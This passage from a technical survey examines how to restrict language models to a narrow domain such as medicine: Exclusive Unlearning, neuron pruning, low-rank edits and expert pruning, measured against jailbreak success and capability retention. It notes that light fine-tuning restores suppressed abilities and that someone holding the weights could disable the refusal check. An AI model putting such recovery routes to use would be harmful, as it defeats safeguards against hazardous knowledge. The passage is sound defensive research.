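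Tests of published medical models mostly show that medical training makes a model less safe. Li, Sun and colleagues wrote 1,100 dangerous medical queries, on subjects such as covert poisoning and overdose, for *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, and a medical version called UltraMedical to 61.2%. Another medical version of the same model reached only 4.8%, so an increase as large as UltraMedical's isn't inevitable. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which uses conversations in Japanese, compared two sizes of Qwen3 with medical models built on them. The medical models had lower safety scores at both sizes, and the drop was larger in the 32-billion-weight model.

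The evidence is mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made some models safer and others less safe, with no significant overall benefit. Only UltraMedical improved consistently, but it did very badly on the poisoning and overdose queries. The two tests cover different kinds of harm, and a model can apparently improve on one while getting worse on the other.

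### How Exclusive Unlearning works

Exclusive Unlearning fine-tunes a model on the retain set and adds a loss term to remove its other abilities. It needs no forget set because the model generates the text it is trained to forget. For a medical assistant, the procedure is as follows.

1. The model receives the opening of a chat, up to the point where a user's message would begin, and continues it. The first 64 tokens serve as an invented user message, and the model then writes a reply of 128 tokens.
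2. Training pushes the model's predictions on this text towards a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely.
3. In the same step, the model trains on medical examples from the retain set in the ordinary way.

Sasaki and colleagues ran 10,000 steps with four invented conversations in each, or 40,000 conversations in all. The combined loss is

$$L(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

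This is the active-scoping objective from earlier, except that text from the model itself, $x \sim p_\theta$, replaces the forget set.

The first expectation is the negative of the model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. Minimising it therefore makes the model as uncertain as possible. To see the link to the uniform distribution, let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $T$ the length of the text. A uniform model gives every text of that length the probability $p_u(x) = V^{-T}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then

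$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_u) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_u(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] + T\log V.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_u) - T\log V.$$

Since $T\log V$ is a constant, lowering the forget term is the same as lowering the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. This divergence can't be negative, so the forget term has a minimum of $-T\log V$, unlike the one in gradient ascent, which has no lower bound.

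Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a model that predicts the next one with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Using natural logarithms, which measure entropy in units called nats, its entropy is

$$-0.7\log 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1\log 0.1 \approx 0.94.$$

The maximum entropy for four tokens is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, which the model would reach if it gave each token a probability of 0.25. The model's entropy is 0.45 below this maximum, and this difference is the KL divergence that training is meant to reduce to zero.

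There is a trap in applying the formula. A programmer might sample texts from the model and simply lower the probability of each one, but on average those updates would cancel out. Probabilities always sum to one, so

$$\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(x) = \nabla\sum_x p_\theta(x) = 0.$$

Training has to act on the whole distribution over next tokens instead of only the token that the model happened to choose. An earlier Japanese version of the work by the same group, *排他的逆学習* (佐々木, 中山 and colleagues, 2026), writes the forget term in such a form:

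$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\theta_0}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})\right)\right].$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. The inner bracket is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the model's prediction. In the four-token example it equals 1.82, which is 0.43 above its minimum of 1.39. That gap is the KL divergence in the other direction, and it is also zero only when all the probabilities are equal.

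In this version, the original model, $\theta_0$, generates the text, because a model loses the ability to write normally as it forgets. The Japanese version also tested gradient ascent in place of the uniform target, but the model lost much of the medicine or mathematics it was supposed to keep. This is unsurprising when the text to forget is drawn from everything the model knows.

### Results against methods that use harmful examples

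Sasaki and colleagues tested two Llama models, with one and three billion weights, and two OLMo models, with one and seven billion. They ran the procedure on each model once with medicine as the retained subject and once with mathematics.

They compared the results with four methods that used negative examples, all of which also trained on the retain set. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) received 40,000 pairs of answers and learned to prefer the better answer in each. The other three received 40,000 harmful questions with answers. One applied gradient ascent to them. Eraser did the same after adding random tokens before and after each question, so that the model would not merely memorise the wording. SKU first trained a copy of the model to be more harmful, then took the change in its weights and subtracted it from the original:

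$$\theta_{\text{SKU}} = \theta_0 - (\theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta_0).$$

Averaged over the four models, the medical results come to:

| Method | Accuracy on medical exams | Summary score | Attack success, plain questions | Attack success, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41–42% | 0.15 | 3.8% | 28.5% |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 41.7% | 0.26 | 17.7% | 48.5% |
| DPO | 42.8% | 0.18 | 1.3% | 14.9% |
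| Gradient ascent | 42.0% | 0.25 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Eraser | 41.4% | 0.21 | 2.4% | 17.6% |
| SKU | 40.1% | 0.12 | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 40.9% | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The plain questions are the set of 217, and the jailbreaks are the set of 2,000 prompts. The summary score measures how far the model's summaries of patients' questions overlap with reference summaries. The original models' accuracy is a range because the paper gives two values for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 42.9% and 47.7%. Exclusive Unlearning slightly improved that model's medical accuracy if the original value was 42.9%, but lowered it by three points if it was 47.7%. The lower figure also appears in another table as the score of one of the altered models, so it may be a copying error.

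Jailbreaks succeed by far the least often with Exclusive Unlearning, but its exam accuracy is about two points lower than DPO's. Training on harmful examples was not enough to prevent jailbreaks. Gradient ascent eliminated harmful answers to plain requests in all four models, but jailbreaks succeeded 42% of the time on the largest model, more often than before the training.

The two smallest models began at 34% and 37% on these exams, where guessing would score a little over 25%, so they had little medical knowledge to lose. The model with seven billion weights, which fell from 51% to 48%, is therefore more informative.

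Sasaki and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate free-form answers from one to five for accuracy, usefulness, comprehensibility and succinctness. On 1,000 questions from real patients, the seven-billion-weight model's average score barely changed, from 3.83 to 3.79, but usefulness fell from 3.08 to 2.65 while succinctness rose from 3.65 to 4.08. A hospital that looked only at the average could miss the drop in usefulness. Retain-only fine-tuning produced nearly the same changes in scores, so the medical examples, not the forgetting term, must have taught the model to give shorter answers.

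In mathematics, the methods that use harmful examples sometimes did as well as Exclusive Unlearning. Gradient ascent brought jailbreak success below 1% in both of the smallest models, and Eraser brought it to zero in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But gradient ascent left it at 42% in the largest model, and Eraser left it at about 45% in the small OLMo model. With Exclusive Unlearning, jailbreak success never exceeded 0.3%. Exclusive Unlearning also kept most of the gain from the mathematical training on grade-school arithmetic problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 18.5% on these problems at the start, 66% after retain-only fine-tuning and 60% after Exclusive Unlearning.

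The comparison favours Exclusive Unlearning in one respect. Attack success falls whenever a model can't answer coherently, and this method makes the model incoherent by default on everything outside the retained subject. DPO is meant to do something harder, which is to make the model refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

The method also needs slightly more guidance than a retain set provides. Sasaki and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the best. For three of the models, the choice hardly mattered between 0.4 and 0.8. But the small OLMo model still answered 12% of the 217 plain harmful questions at $\lambda = 0.8$, and none at 0.95. Someone without harmful questions to test on would have had no reason to prefer 0.95.

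### The rule that turns gibberish into a refusal

A model with near-uniform predictions doesn't decline a request. It produces a string of unrelated words, and a patient who asked about something outside medicine would see nonsense. Sasaki and colleagues therefore add a check when the model runs. It generates 256 tokens, picks 32 of those positions at random (the set $S$) and computes

$$\Delta(x) = \left|\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_u\right) - \log V\right|.$$

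If the predictions are close enough to uniform, the system discards the text and returns a fixed sentence saying that it can't answer.

By the identity above, each KL divergence equals $\log V$ minus the entropy at that position, so $\Delta(x)$ is the average entropy of the predictions. The threshold is 5 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about 148 tokens. A uniform prediction over Llama's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens would have an entropy of almost 12 nats, so the rule counts an input as forgotten well before the output is uniform. The published samples of gibberish fit this, as they contain many words such as "hypertension" and "cholesterol". The model seems to spread its predictions over the vocabulary of its medical training more than over its full vocabulary.

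The rule affects the scores less than one might expect. In the smallest Llama model, thresholds of 1, 3 and 5 nats gave almost identical attack rates, none above 0.4%. Outputs seem to be either fairly confident or very uncertain, with few in between. However, the fixed sentence guarantees that the automatic judge counts a forgotten input as safe, whatever words the gibberish contains. Sasaki and colleagues gave gradient ascent and Eraser the same benefit.

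The rule mainly changes how the result looks. A low attack rate here doesn't mean the model recognised a request as harmful, since it would return the same sentence to someone who asked for a poem. Anyone with a copy of the weights could switch the check off, but they would then get the gibberish.

### Why the model's own text worked best

Sasaki and colleagues repeated the medical training with two other sources of text to forget: Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. Both left more harmful answers than the model's own text did. Their explanation is that a model's own writing better reflects what that model knows than an outside corpus does.

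The format could also have helped, since the self-generated text consists of a user's message and a reply, as an attack does. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in the Japanese version the model started from only a beginning-of-text marker, without a chat format, and its own text still worked better than both corpora.

The Verilog experiment by Marek and colleagues gives some independent support. They prompted the same small Llama model with the same kind of marker, and it wrote the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program. They used such text for the opposite purpose, to preserve the model's old predictions, and it protected general knowledge as well as real pretraining text did. If a model's own text covers its abilities well enough to preserve them, it may also work for suppressing them.

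The way the text is sampled matters a great deal. Sasaki and colleagues used a temperature of 2.0, which flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token. In the four-token example, it would lower the top probability from 0.7 to 0.47. They also allowed only the 100 likeliest tokens at each position. They then changed one setting at a time in the smallest Llama model:

| Change to the self-generated text | Attack success, plain questions | Attack success, jailbreaks |
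|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Temperature 0.7, so less varied text | 30.9% | 21.6% |
| No limit on which tokens the model may pick | 28.1% | 61.6% |
| User messages of 16 tokens instead of 64 | 0.0% | 39.9% |
| Replies of 16 tokens instead of 128 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 4,000 conversations instead of 40,000 | 9.7% | 0.4% |

These figures are for the larger set of questions and its jailbreak version. Text that is too predictable covers too little, and text sampled with no limit on the tokens is probably close to noise, which would never appear in a real request. A temperature of 1.0 worked as well as 2.0.

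The two rows on length suggest that the model learns which inputs should produce uncertain output, more than it unlearns the contents of particular answers. Shortening the replies made no difference, although most of the model's knowledge would appear there. Shortening the invented user messages let many jailbreaks through, perhaps because jailbreaks are long and the model was no longer trained on long messages. The last row is further evidence that the model learns about inputs, since 4,000 invented conversations can hardly have covered every harmful subject, yet training on them still stopped nearly all the jailbreaks.

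### Why training from scratch failed

Training a new model on the retain set alone, rather than making an existing model forget everything else, failed in experiments by Sasaki and colleagues. Their new models had the architecture of Llama-3.2-1B, started from random weights and saw 40,000 retain examples each, but never learned to write. The medical model answered questions by repeating "the" or strings of commas, and the mathematical one mostly produced isolated numbers and equals signs.

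The amount of text explains most of this. According to Marek and colleagues, efficient pretraining takes 7 to 20 tokens per weight, or at least seven billion tokens for a model of this size. If a medical example has 250 tokens, 40,000 examples contain ten million tokens, less than a five-hundredth of that. A model trained with Exclusive Unlearning therefore has to get its general command of language from the original model's weights, which also hold everything else.

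### What survives near medicine

The forgetting was uneven outside the retained subject as well. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on arithmetic and on MMLU, the broad academic exam, fell to zero or to the level of guessing. On ARC-Easy, which has mostly four-option school science questions, it fell only from 76% to 48%.

To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues took the activations in the smallest Llama model's last layer just before it begins to answer, and plotted them in two dimensions for medical questions, general questions, harmful questions and jailbreaks. Some general questions lay close to the medical ones, and the model could still answer many of these, such as what to eat when sick, how to fall asleep and what genes are made of. The retain term preserves the model's behaviour on medical inputs, and also helps preserve it on inputs with similar activations.

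The same plots suggest why jailbreaks worked against gradient ascent. Wrapping a harmful question in a role-play moves its activations away from those of other harmful questions and towards those of general ones. Gradient ascent had changed the model's behaviour only in the harmful region, so it did not cover these prompts. Exclusive Unlearning had changed the model's behaviour in the general region as well.

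Plots of this kind are rough evidence, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances. Similarity to medicine also doesn't explain every prompt the model could still answer, which included a request for an apology email to a customer and a question about nuclear fusion.

Multiple-choice tests may also detect knowledge that doesn't show in the model's own writing. Suppose training flattens the four-token prediction from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24). The KL divergence falls from 0.45 to about 0.002, which is almost perfect as measured by the loss, but the right token still ranks first. A test that compares the probabilities of the listed options would count the answer as correct. Some of the school science may have survived in this way, but arithmetic did not, since the model had to write out its answers and got almost none right.

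For the hospital, virology remains the awkward case, because Exclusive Unlearning provides no way to mark a boundary inside the neighbourhood it preserves.

### What 400 ordinary examples bring back

The method's main limit is that a little more training can undo much of the removal. As described earlier, training on 400 general-purpose instructions brought the attack success rate back up to about 40%. Those instructions came from a collection called Alpaca. The removal had used 40,000 self-generated conversations, a hundred times as many examples.

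Alpaca is a dataset of ordinary instructions, so 400 examples from it could hardly have taught the model the harmful material. The knowledge must have still been in the weights, and a little training on general requests made it usable again. Unlearning had therefore suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it, which fits the signs that the model had learned when to produce gibberish more than it had lost the knowledge.

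The 40% figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which model or set of questions it refers to, and the original models ranged from 0% on one set of plain questions to 52.5% on one set of jailbreaks. The retain-only results also show that harmless fine-tuning weakens safety training in unaltered models, so some of the rise may come from lost refusals as well as recovered abilities. Fine-tuning the original model on the same 400 examples would separate the two effects.

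Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards. A hospital that keeps the weights on its own servers could meet that condition, but it would have to give up routine updates, since even a small batch of new examples, such as instructions for booking appointments, might restore the abilities that training had suppressed. One possible remedy is to distill the altered model into a new network. Another is to remove the parts of the network that aren't needed for medicine instead of altering the outputs.

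## Pruning the parts that the wanted task does not use

A neuron in a language model computes one number from the previous layer's output. The hospital could run its assistant on medical questions, find the neurons that the answers depend on and delete the others. It wouldn't need a forget set, because the medical examples would show what to keep, and a little extra training could not switch the deleted neurons back on. This would remove all the other skills if each skill had its own neurons, but in *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied small artificial networks and a language model and found that skills are often spread over many neurons that other skills also use.

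### Scoring each part by what the wanted task loses

A part that one can prune is a group of weights $g$, such as all the weights that lead into and out of one neuron. Michaud and colleagues define its ablation score as the change in the in-scope loss when those weights become zero:

$$s_g = \left|L_{\text{in}}(\theta) - L_{\text{in}}(\theta_g^*)\right|,$$

where $\theta_g^*$ is the model without the group. Say the loss on medical text is 1.30. If it rises to 1.31 without neuron A and to 1.80 without neuron B, their scores are 0.01 and 0.50, and neuron A goes first. Pruning then continues up the ranking until the network is small enough. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a neuron that makes medical answers worse also scores highly and stays. The formula also tests neurons one at a time, so two neurons that can stand in for each other may both score close to zero, although the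 model needs one of them.

Measuring these scores directly takes a separate run through the data for every neuron, and the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.2-1B alone have about 131,000. The attribution score is a cheaper estimate:

$$\hat{s}_g = \left|\sum_{i \in g} \frac{\partial L_{\text{in}}}{\partial \theta_i}\,(-\theta_i)\right|.$$

The derivative measures how steeply the loss changes with a weight, and $-\theta_i$ is the change that brings the weight to zero. For a neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and slopes 0.04 and 0.30, the estimated change in loss is $0.04 \times (-0.5) + 0.30 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. A single gradient computation gives the slopes for every weight in the network.

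The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, which can make it badly wrong in a trained model. If the loss is $(\theta - 1)^2$ and training has reached $\theta = 1$, the slope is zero and so is the attribution score, but deleting the weight raises the loss by 1. Michaud and colleagues compared attribution scores with the measured effects of deletion in Llama-3.2-1B on a batch of Python code. The correlation between their logarithms was 0.80 for neurons. For dimensions of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, it was only 0.05, which makes the attribution score close to useless there.

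The group lasso prepares a network for pruning by training it further on the in-scope data with an added penalty $\lambda R(\theta)$, where

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}.$$

If one neuron has weights 3 and 4 and another has weights 0 and 0, the penalty is $5 + 0 = 5$. If the first has weights 3 and 0 and the second has 0 and 4, the penalty is $3 + 4 = 7$, even though the individual weights are the same size. Training therefore tends to set all the weights in some neurons to zero and concentrate what the task needs in the rest.

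### Why start from a general model

Instead of pruning, a developer could train a small network on the wanted task alone. Michaud and colleagues built a toy task to see when this fails. Each input has four control bits and 64 other bits, and each control bit is tied to four of those 64. When only one control bit is on, the network must report the parity of its four bits, that is, whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. When all four control bits are on, the network must report the parity of all 16 tied bits.

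Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it.

Parity is hard to learn gradually because flipping any one bit flips the answer, so even 15 of the 16 bits predict it no better than chance. A network that has already learned the four small parities only has to combine four results. The effect of depth fits this explanation. Networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task less often (19 of 40) and more slowly than those with two, and widening that layer to give them as many weights as the two-layer networks didn't help (16 of 40).

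If useful skills build on one another in this way, a narrow model may need broad training first, so it makes sense to train a general model and then cut it down. Lack of broad training, along with the shortage of text, may also explain why the models that Sasaki and colleagues trained from random weights never learned to write. However, Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a large body of text. A big medical library would also contain plenty of simple material, so the experiment doesn't show that a medical model must first learn to code.

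### How the unwanted skill survived pruning

For the pruning test, the networks learned two families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and their composite. Michaud and colleagues tried to remove one composite task and keep the other, using ablation scores computed only on the one they wanted to keep.

Accuracy on the wanted task fell quickly as neurons were pruned, but 1,000 more training steps could restore it even in heavily pruned networks. This training often partly restored the unwanted task too, even in networks pruned as far as possible while still allowing the wanted task to recover. A thousand steps are too few to learn a composite parity from scratch, so part of the circuitry for the unwanted task must have survived pruning. Some neurons had high ablation scores for tasks in both families, so keeping them for one task preserved them for the other.

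The result varied with the network's width and random seed. In some networks, the two families were separate enough for pruning to remove the unwanted skill permanently. A developer with only in-scope data couldn't tell whether their network was one of these.

Group lasso training solved the problem in this setting. After 10,000 steps on the wanted task with $\lambda = 0.001$, the network could lose more of its neurons without harm, and the unwanted task did not come back at any level of pruning. The loss on the wanted task protects the weights it uses, and the penalty shrinks the others, whatever they were for. This is how passive scoping should work, and it used no examples of the unwanted skill at any stage.

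### Handwritten digits and Python code

Michaud and colleagues then compared pruning with other ways of making a small specialist. The specialist had to recognise only the even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 97% accuracy. They pruned a general network with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each, either by group lasso or by attribution scores followed by more training. They also trained small networks from scratch and distilled others by training them to imitate the general network's outputs.

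For a given amount of data, both kinds of pruning reached 97% accuracy with fewer neurons than distillation or training from scratch. Those two methods couldn't reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, while aggressive pruning could go lower. The group lasso was very sensitive to its settings. Pruning fast, letting accuracy collapse and then repairing it often worked best.

The language experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, with Python files from GitHub as the only in-scope data. Deleting even a few of the neurons with the lowest attribution scores sharply raised the loss on Python. Group lasso training made the network easier to prune but slightly worse at Python. A short period of further training repaired the pruning damage even without group lasso, so Michaud and colleagues judged it more efficient to skip group lasso, prune, and then train further.

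They compared this recipe with new networks of nine sizes, trained either from scratch on Python or by distillation from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a model of a given size, pruning needed clearly less data to reach a given loss on Python. They didn't count the enormous amount of text used to train Llama-3.2-1B, so the comparison applies to developers who already have a general model. Michaud and colleagues call the finding tentative, partly because they didn't tune the training settings for each size.

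Michaud and colleagues also pruned parts at random. The models pruned by attribution score started out better, but after enough recovery training the randomly pruned ones did about as well, which makes it doubtful that the scores had identified the neurons for Python. In one comparison, the researchers removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream dimensions. When the model pruned by attribution score got back to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. The ability to predict Python seems to be spread so widely that almost any half of the network holds enough to rebuild it, and the same could be true of virology.

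The other limit, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, is that they tested the pruned models only on Python. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the small model had lost its knowledge of chemistry. The toy networks give some reason to worry, because their unwanted skill often survived plain pruning, the method that worked best on Llama. The group lasso did remove the skill from the toy networks, but they did not test whether it removes unwanted abilities from a language model. The results suggest that the hospital could use pruning to make a small medical model, but they provide hardly any evidence that the model would be safe.

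### Scores and edits that use the unwanted skill

Looking only at medical data, one can't distinguish a neuron that serves virology from one that does very little at all. An earlier method, described by Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, makes that distinction by scoring each neuron $n$ on a forget set as well:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I_{\text{forget}}(n)}{I_{\text{retain}}(n) + \epsilon}.$$

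Here $I$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on a dataset, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text has a score of about 6, and selective pruning deletes it early. A neuron that averages 0.02 on both datasets has a score of about 1. A method that used only the other text would probably delete this nearly inactive neuron first, with little effect on the model's coding.

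Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for deleted ones. In OPT, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, they could reduce accuracy at predicting code by about 80% with a 20% drop in accuracy on general text, or by about 35% with only a 5% drop. Coding was easier to separate from general text than Python was from other programming languages.

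The model's training also mattered. The largest gap between the drop on code and the drop on general text was 60 percentage points in a smaller OPT model and 46 in Pythia, a model of similar size. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect the difference comes from dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. OPT's developers used it, but Pythia's did not.

They also swapped the two datasets, so that the model kept code and lost general text. This version is close to passive scoping, because a ready-made general corpus represents everything other than code and nobody has to list dangerous abilities. Performance again fell more on general text than on code, the skill they meant to keep. They guessed that pruning erases behaviour more thoroughly than other methods, but did not run a relearning test to check, because they considered it too expensive.

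If a skill is spread across the whole network, it may be better to change many weights slightly than to delete a few neurons. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) do this with low-rank edits in *SCALPEL*. For each weight matrix $W$, they learn a change $\Delta W$ proportional to $BA$, where $B$ has two columns and $A$ has two rows. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 4.2 million entries, but only 8,192 numbers define the change, which leaves little room to alter anything else.

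The training data are questions with a right and a wrong answer, and training lowers

$$\log p(\text{right}) - \log p(\text{wrong}),$$

with the aim of making the two equally likely. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the difference is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and at equality it is zero. The formula doesn't stop at zero, though, so only the penalties and the length of training keep the model from going on to prefer wrong answers. One of the penalties keeps the edit quiet on ordinary text.

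In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on five target skills, including translation and moral reasoning, fell by 20 to 43 percentage points. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, stayed at 11.1 or 11.2. Average accuracy over 24 kinds of task, originally 50%, ended between 47% and 50%. Fu and colleagues repeated the test for common-sense reasoning on six models, and accuracy fell by between 10 points (Qwen3) and 38 points (Ministral).

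The edit needs little supervision, only 200 to 400 examples per skill, which a language model wrote and people filtered. But somebody still has to name the skill, as in all active scoping, and a 20-point drop in accuracy leaves much of the skill intact. Fu and colleagues measured accuracy right after the edit, without further training. Because the edit makes a small addition to the weights and otherwise leaves them unchanged, it seems more likely to suppress the skill than to remove it.

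### Pruning experts with in-domain data

Mixture-of-experts models look like better candidates for pruning. Their feed-forward layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, has 256 experts in each such layer. Idle experts still take up memory, so developers have a commercial reason to delete the ones they don't need. The studies below mostly aim to save memory, so they count any ability that survives outside the target domain as a bonus.

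Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, needed only 25 examples per domain, each consisting of a question and the model's own answer. They score an expert by

$$I = \sum_t g_t\,\|e_t\|\,\left(1 - \cos(h_t, \tilde{h}_t)\right),$$

where $g_t$ is the weight that the router gives the expert on token $t$ and $\|e_t\|$ is the size of the expert's output. The last factor compares the token's activations before and after the experts act. It gives more weight to tokens that the experts change a lot.

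With the best-scoring half of its experts and no retraining, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 66.6% on tests in the chosen domains, compared with 67.2% for the full model. A random half averaged 17.4%, so selection matters a great deal when no recovery training follows. Dong and colleagues also tested three of the pruned models outside their domains (all figures are percentages):

| Examples used to choose the experts | Competition mathematics | Coding | Science | Operating-system tasks | Medicine | Finance |
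|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 4.2 | 75.9 | 57.5 |

Pruning weakened out-of-scope abilities, some of them greatly, but only performance on the operating-system tasks fell close to zero. A model pruned for mathematics still solved 46% of the coding problems. The model pruned for science kept most of its ability in medicine, which suggests that one pruned for medicine would keep much of its ability in biology. A hospital could therefore save half the memory by pruning a model, but it couldn't rely on pruning to remove the model's knowledge of virology.

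Harsher pruning damages the wanted task too. When only a quarter of the experts were kept, DeepSeek-R1's medical score fell from 92.7% to 26.6%. DeepSeek-V3, a related model that doesn't reason at length, fell only from 87.5% to 84.6%.

Studies of other models found similar results. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) used arithmetic problems to choose which half of the experts to keep in OLMoE, a small open model. The model kept 97% of its arithmetic score, but its average on multiple-choice tests fell from 66.8% to 54.0%. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), accuracy on the broad MMLU exam rose from 56.3% to 58.5% after pruning with mathematical problems. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026), models pruned for four languages could still translate Russian, Mandarin and Spanish,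 which were not used to choose the experts.

Writing code seems more fragile under pruning than answering multiple-choice questions. *AIMER* (2026) reports tests on a model called ERNIE with half its experts removed. The average coding score was 1.2% when general web text was used to choose which experts to remove, and 45.7% when code was used. Multiple-choice accuracy was similar either way, at 59.2% with web text and 57.7% with code, so pruning for coding removed little more general knowledge than pruning with web text did.

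### Why whole experts are the wrong unit

Some experts are needed for every task. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that deleting three particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity from 8.7 to 59.9, while deleting three others left it at 8.7. Any usable model has to keep such experts, along with any unneeded abilities stored in them.

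Specialisation is clearer in individual neurons than in whole experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons inside the experts of six models by how much they contributed to text from different domains, including medicine. They kept the top 6.25% for each sample of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Chance would give about 6%. So some neurons are specific to a domain, but they sit in experts that also process text from other domains. Pruning whole experts therefore removes some wanted neurons and leaves some unwanted ones in place.

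The format of the examples also affects which parts are selected. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form writing on the same kind of content, and the neurons selected for each format overlapped by only 35% on average. A hospital that chose what to keep using only exam questions might therefore damage its assistant's ability to explain a diagnosis. When Dong and colleagues left the model's answers out of the examples for mathematics, the score dropped from 79% to 66%.

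Developers could instead train a model so that its experts divide by subject. In *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), the router picks a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Experts for subjects such as health and politics emerge without anyone labeling the documents. In an ordinary model trained on the same data, the groupings reflected things like prepositions and definite articles. When only a quarter of the experts were kept, the ordinary model lost more than 10 percentage points on the chosen subject, while EMO lost about 1. One example was enough to choose which experts to keep.

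With all its experts present, EMO performs about as well as the ordinary model, but its modularity has to come from pretraining. The better selection method that Dong and colleagues developed did not make the ordinary model work well with only a subset of its experts. Wang and colleagues measured only the abilities each subset kept, so it is still unknown whether a subset chosen for medicine would have lost its ability to code. They mention restricting access to risky biomedical knowledge only as a future use.

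### Moving dangerous knowledge into experts made for removal

With labelled harmful data, a developer can reorganise an existing model before pruning it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. They then train the model further, so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router, and general text updates only the old experts and the router. This adapts gradient routing, a way of controlling which weights learn from which data, to a model that has already finished pretraining. After this training, they delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

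On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions fell from 83% to 32%, and putting the deleted experts back raised it to 81%. The new experts evidently held what the model needed to answer. In a second model, Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues compared deleting the new experts with deleting the same number of original experts at random. Random deletion left accuracy practically unchanged at 79%, while deleting the new experts lowered it to 64%. The RMU cleanup step then lowered it to 30%, so in that model the cleanup caused more of the fall than the deletion did.

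Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. Biosecurity accuracy rose from 32% to 43% in their model, and from 44% to 78% in a model treated with RMU alone. The comparison is not fully direct, because they fine-tuned their own model with the removable experts in place to absorb hazardous material, then deleted those experts again. A developer can do that, but someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have the experts to attach. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can keep updating a model without bringing the hazard back, but it provides little evidence about what an attacker could recover by retraining it.

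Unlike in-domain pruning, the method needs a forget set for each hazard. It also lowers accuracy in neighbouring subjects. When it removed biosecurity knowledge from the study's three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the lost MMLU accuracy, though they make up only 15% of the exam's questions. That loss would matter more to a hospital than to most users.

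## Blocking out-of-scope requests without deleting the ability

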